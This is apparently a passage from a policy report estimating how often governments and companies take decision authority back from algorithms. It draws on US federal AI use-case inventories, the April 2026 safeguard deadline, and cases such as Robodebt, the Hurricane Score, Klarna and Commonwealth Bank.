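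These studies don't show that organisations are generally too loyal to algorithms and individuals too fickle, because neither kind of study includes a fair mixture of good and bad systems. The experimenters deliberately used a model that was better than people, so abandoning it was always a mistake. The researchers who collected campaigns looked for harmful algorithms, so keeping one was usually a mistake.

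In the experiments, participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. If that holds at work, staff whose judgment the software replaces may want it removed sooner than the managers who bought it. Managers could then dismiss accurate complaints as wounded pride, or act on unfounded ones.

### Can every system be repaired?

Some critics believe that certain algorithms should not exist in any form, while others worry that removing one will bring back worse human decisions. Clarifying what the complaint is about resolves part of this disagreement.

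Epic, a US hospital software company, had a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside investigations from 2021 on found that it was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. Epic rebuilt the model with different inputs and a different definition of what it predicted, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Everyone involved wanted hospitals to catch sepsis early, so a more accurate model would resolve the complaint.

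Some objections to automated systems would remain even if the systems were accurate. Johnson and colleagues point out that a surveillance tool that works better could still lead to more imprisonment or separate more families. The campaign group Foxglove, which Redden and colleagues cite, calls facial recognition "intrinsically prone to harmful outcomes" and thinks that regulation cannot fix it. But Redden and colleagues also report that 13 American cities banned the technology because of concerns about bias and inaccuracy, which suppliers can reduce. If the software became accurate for everyone, a city that banned it for those reasons would have to reconsider, unless it also objected to the police identifying people in the street.

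Robodebt was beyond repair for a more ordinary reason, because its income data lacked the detail that the law required.

A large body of research supports caution about withdrawal. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis by Grove and others of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Algorithms were 10 percent more accurate than people on average, and did better far more often than they did worse. If a child-welfare office turns off its software, somebody still has to decide which families to visit, and that person may be biased or tired. Redden and colleagues, who are mostly critical of automated systems, accept that human assessment has its own biases.

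The average result of studies comparing people with evidence-based formulas is a poor guide to a particular system that has already failed. An agency may never have checked whether its own software is based on evidence. What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, built and tested models to predict risk in child welfare and did not find evidence that they worked well.

The research also covers predictions that someone can check later, such as whether a patient will recover. But the number of hours of help a disabled person should get depends partly on what the state owes them, so no one can check it against a later outcome. According to Johnson and colleagues, some organisations valued automation because the nurses who had assessed people before had "too much empathy" to cut their hours of help. Many patients would consider the nurses' decisions better than the automated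 ones, and an official trying to save money would disagree.

The total number of errors can hide who suffers from them, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 cases a month, 200 of them from a minority group, and compares the errors its software makes with those its staff make.

| | Wrong decisions by software | Wrong decisions by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group (200 cases) | 60 | 20 |
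| Everyone else (800 cases) | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 100 |

The software makes 10 percent fewer mistakes overall but is wrong about the minority group three times as often. If the agency gives decisions back to its staff, 40 fewer people in that group will get a wrong decision each month, and 50 more people outside it will. Supporters and opponents of withdrawal can both cite these figures accurately. Fixing the software to help the minority without harming anyone else would be better than either option, but Amsterdam tried hard to do this with its welfare model and failed.

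Redden and colleagues want governments to show that a system is safe and effective before they introduce it. This is sensible, and the test should also measure the human process the system will replace. Without those figures, nobody can say later whether withdrawal would make decisions better or worse. The human process may also no longer exist by then. When the eating disorders association shut down Tessa, it had already dismissed the staff who answered its helpline.

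## How often organisations take authority back

Nobody knows how often organisations take authority back from automated systems, because nobody has counted the systems that had it. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that governments had stopped after putting them into use. That would be 3.1 percent of the total if those governments were running 1,000 systems, but 0.31 percent if they were running 10,000. The real number of stopped systems may be higher, since the researchers could only find those that had left a public trace. If they found a third of them, the two rates would rise to 9.3 and 0.93 percent, making the highest of these estimates 30 times the lowest.

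Johnson and colleagues counted 24 abandonments among 40 cases. This 60 percent share is not a general rate of abandonment, because all 40 cases involved a campaign against the algorithm. If there were also 4,000 algorithms that nobody campaigned against and nobody dropped, the overall rate would be 24 in 4,040, or 0.6 percent.

A rate also needs a time period, because 31 withdrawals among 1,000 systems in one year is a much higher rate than 31 over ten years. It needs a consistent unit too. If each pause in trading a single stock counted as a withdrawal, those pauses would make up almost all withdrawals.

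### The US government's list of AI uses

The best available denominator for this rate comes from the US government. Civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include uses still in development and those retired since the previous list.

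AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, gives the stage of each entry for 2025. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

| Stage | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |
| Total | 3,611 | 100% |

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also puts the retired share at roughly 9 percent. That figure is correct for the list as a whole but understates the retirement rate, because OMB's definition lets an agency mark a use as retired only if it reported that use the year before. The many entries that first appeared in 2025 therefore could not count as retired. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it started listing research projects it had previously left out.

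The 314 retirements should instead be divided by the number of entries in 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) gave a first count of 1,757 in December 2024, before some agencies had reported. The total later reached 2,133, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Agencies retired 14.7 percent of their listed uses in about a year based on the later total, or 17.9 percent based on the first count. News reports also disagree about growth because they use different totals. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compared 2025 with the early count and found a 105 percent increase, while FedScoop found an increase of nearly 70 percent.

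### What agencies mean by "retired"

The one-in-seven figure may overstate how often agencies switch off systems in use, because OMB's definition of retirement covers uses whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued". An agency that drops a half-built model reports it the same way as one that switches off a system after ten years.

Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, retired 72 of the 227 AI uses on its 2024 list, or 32 percent. Of those 227, 130 were in operation and 97 were not.

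At least one of the 72, MARS, had never gone into operation. It was meant to sort problem reports about VA's new health-record system and pick out those that might affect patients' safety. VA listed it as "initiated" in 2024 and retired in 2025. The other 71 may have been unfinished projects, working systems or a mix, so VA stopped somewhere between none and 55 percent of its 130 working systems. The number of active uses rose from 130 to 138, but that doesn't narrow the range, because new systems may have replaced old ones.

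Other agencies' lists also contain many unfinished projects. In 2024, HHS, the federal health department, listed 271 uses, of which 104 were in operation and 151 were at earlier stages.

OMB doesn't ask agencies why they retired a use. Military Times found no reasons for individual retirements in VA's list, although a VA spokesman said the department discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance with the rules. Some uses may have been retired because a contract ran out or because a better product took over the same decisions. In the second case, the agency has changed its software without taking back any authority.

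OMB also does not ask whether a person must approve the output. The closest item on its form is a "high-impact" label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies can apply that label whether or not an official reviews each decision, so it covers both systems that advise officials and systems that act alone.

### Systems that the list leaves out

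Some withdrawals of authority would never be recorded as retirements. If Michigan had kept an inventory like this, its unemployment agency would have listed MiDAS as deployed both before and after it stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone.

OMB's definition of AI also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. So a US agency that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would not have to list the system, and could start or stop using it without changing the figures.

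Entries can also disappear. For the 2024 list, OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) told agencies not to remove previously reported uses that had been retired. The 2025 rules let them drop a use after listing it as retired once. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further and deleted its entry for AskTSA, a tool that had helped staff sort and summarise travellers' questions since December 2024. DHS gave no explanation, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

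Following a system from one year to the next is hard even when the agency means to be open. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) could match only a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name, because some agencies don't keep a permanent identifier for each use. That leaves up to about 1,100 entries from 2024 without a match. Agencies probably renamed some of these, and others may have moved into a separate list of common commercial tools, such as software that transcribes meetings. The 2024 list also included the US Agency for International Development, which the government dismantled in 2025, so any of its systems that stopped did so for reasons unrelated to how well they worked.

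If every unmatched use had stopped, about two-thirds of the uses on the 2024 list would have ended within a year, including the 314 officially retired. That is surely far too high, but the data can't rule it out. Earlier lists were no more reliable. GAO reviewed 23 civilian agencies' inventories and recommended that 15 of the agencies add missing information and correct their data.

### Did the April 2026 deadline stop anything?

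Counting how often organisations take authority back should be easier when a rule applies to a known group of systems on a known date. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually known as M-25-21, set such a rule on 3 April 2025. It gave agencies 365 days to put safeguards around high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing checks and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply. Limited pilots were exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive individual requirements.

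The 2025 list had 445 high-impact uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop's reporters asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The table gives the clearest answers.

| Agency | What it did or reported |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without giving a number |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, without giving a number |
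| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact uses from deployed to retired or pre-deployment, and kept 90 |
| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing, but its new list showed one high-impact pilot as retired |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had another in use that did not yet meet every requirement |

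The memo probably led agencies to stop some uses. Labor's statement is the most direct evidence, though nobody outside the department can tell whether the department stopped one use or 20. VA stopped four, about 4 percent of the 94 high-impact uses it had deployed. Some of the four went back to pre-deployment, which looks more like a suspension than a permanent end, since VA could finish the paperwork and switch them on again.

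DHS missed the deadline and published its update in July. It had retired four uses, three of them high-impact. With VA's four and the State Department's pilot, the total is eight high-impact uses, or 1.8 percent of 445. Attributing all eight to the memo goes too far, because DHS gave no reasons for retiring its uses.

Relabelling was an easier way to comply. Among the uses Brookings could match between the two years, agencies had removed 32 from the higher-risk category, usually because they said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. In July, DHS changed the listed stage of a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot and deleted the tool's safeguard information. Nothing published shows that officers use it any less, although the new stage suggests that DHS scaled it back.

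The number of AI uses that agencies stopped looks small next to the number with missing safeguard information. AI Analytics found that agencies had left the safeguard questions blank for roughly seven in ten high-impact uses. A blank doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work, and many of these uses were not yet deployed. But Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Either agencies had done a lot of work without reporting it, or many were running systems that the memo required them to stop.

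A previous deadline, in December 2024, had much the same result. Under the Biden administration's version of the rule, OMB gave agencies another year for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024). But Tech Policy Press reported that DHS shut down two systems by the end of 2024. One looked for signs of fraud in the text of asylum claims, and the other predicted whether officials would approve a type of immigration application. It is unclear whether the deadline contributed to the shutdowns.

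### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score, the most prominent system on DHS's July list of retirements, shows why even a confirmed stop is hard to classify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since February 2019 to rate the risk that people would disappear while ICE supervised them outside detention. Scores ran from one (lowest risk) to five (highest).

Fortune (2024) reported that the model used factors such as a person's past violations, how long they had been in the programme and whether they had a travel document. DHS said that officers considered the score along with other information when deciding how to handle a case. By that account, the software only gave advice, so ICE didn't take back any decision authority when it stopped using it. In practice, officers may have followed the score almost every time, but DHS's inventory entry doesn't show how often they departed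 from it.

ICE didn't say why it stopped using the score. In the January list, it still credited the score with finding patterns that officers might miss by hand, according to *Hurricane Score*, DHS AI Explorer's copy of the department's data. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. That is plausible after seven years of use, but a new contractor or a wish to avoid the safeguard requirements would explain the timing just as well.

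### Public registers in the Netherlands and Britain

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom also publish lists of government algorithms, and both let agencies mark an algorithm as no longer in use. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, preserves information about a system the city scrapped. Dividing the withdrawn entries by the total would still not give a rate for either country.

The Dutch register opened in December 2022, almost three years after the court ended SyRI, and most public bodies joined without a general legal duty to do so. An agency that registers voluntarily is likely to start with systems it is happy to defend. In Britain, the government told central departments in early 2024 that they had to publish records, but the register still had very few at the end of that year. If a department dropped a tool before publishing its record, the tool would never appear in the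 register.

Registers like these are more useful for finding cases than for counting them. A researcher can look up a retired entry and ask the agency what happened, which a list of press reports doesn't allow.

### Why business surveys hide the firms that stop

Private companies have no such duty, so the evidence on them comes from surveys. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. Its headline result is the share of firms using AI at the time, which can rise even while many firms stop using it.

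If 100 of 1,000 firms use AI, and over a year 30 of them stop and 50 others start, the survey would show use rising from 10 to 12 percent. It would show the same rise if no firms had stopped and 20 had started. The Bureau asks the same firms more than once, so researchers with access to individual answers could tell these cases apart.

Even then, the question is about whether a firm uses AI, not what the AI is allowed to do. A firm that tried a chatbot for drafting letters and lost interest would count as having stopped, although it took back no authority. If a lender stopped letting software refuse loans by itself but still used it to summarise applications, it would have withdrawn authority and still count as a user.

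### Abandoned projects

The most quoted figures about companies giving up on AI come from surveys of failed projects. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42 percent of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. It surveyed just over 1,000 people in IT and business roles in North America and Europe.

The phrase "before these reached production" excludes nearly every case relevant to this report, because a cancelled pilot has usually had no authority to take back. A pilot on real customers can be an exception if the software acts alone on a small group. The survey is decent evidence that companies find AI projects hard to finish, but it doesn't measure how often they stop systems that are already making decisions. A company could have answered yes while every system it had in operation kept running.

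The 42 percent is also a share of companies rather than projects, so a firm that dropped two of its three ideas counts the same as one that dropped 60 of 100. The year-on-year jump may partly reflect how many firms had rushed into generative AI trials, since a company that starts more experiments can expect more of them to fail.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Articles sometimes cite this forecast as if the projects had already failed.

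### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies that changed course in 2025 would be hard to classify in any of these surveys. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The assistant answered questions and dealt with requests such as refunds without a person approving each reply.

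In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The AI assistant still answered most chats, although headlines treated the change as a retreat from AI. If more customers now choose a person, the software decides fewer cases, which is a mild form of narrowing. If they don't, Klarna has only added staff. Klarna could truthfully answer yes to a survey asking whether it had gone back to hiring people and no to one asking whether it had abandoned AI.

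In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service roles because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls staff had to answer. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant, apologised, and let the staff keep their jobs.

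The bank had misjudged how much work the bot could take over, and the union forced it to correct that. The correction applied to the staff, and the bank did not announce any new limit on the bot, so this case does not count as taking authority back. Still, a bank that has kept its staff can take calls back from a bot much more easily than one that has let them go.

### Is there a supportable range?

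For decision authority in general, there isn't one. The sources count other things, and they err in different directions.

| Problem with the US federal list | Effect on a count of withdrawals |
|---|---|
| Cancelled projects appear as retired | Too high |
| Some retired tools only gave advice | Too high |
| A successor may have taken over the same decisions | Too high |
| Agencies delete or rename entries without explanation | Too low for deletions, too high if a renamed system looks retired |
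| Systems with reduced authority remain listed as deployed | Too low |
| A system can start and stop between two annual lists | Too low |
| Rule-based and military systems are missing | Too low |

The true rate could be above or below 15 percent. Many retirements were not withdrawals of authority, but most of the 2,133 uses on the 2024 list probably had no authority either, so the denominator has to shrink too. Suppose 200 of the listed uses involved systems that could act alone. The rate for systems with authority would be 10 percent if 20 of those were among the 314 retirements, and 30 percent if 60 were.

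US civilian agencies reported ending about 15 percent of their listed AI uses in roughly a year, including projects that never started work. When a deadline required agencies to stop high-impact uses that lacked safeguards, public records showed changes to around 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of the deployed ones at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Neither figure is strong evidence about companies, which have different reasons for stopping and rarely have to disclose it.

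Existing research methods could produce a better estimate. Someone would have to list every system in use on a given day, record what each could do without approval, and check the same systems a year later. OMB's form already has fields for an identifier and a start date. If it also had fields for a stop date, the reason for stopping, and whether a person must approve the output, it would produce a usable rate for the US government within two years.
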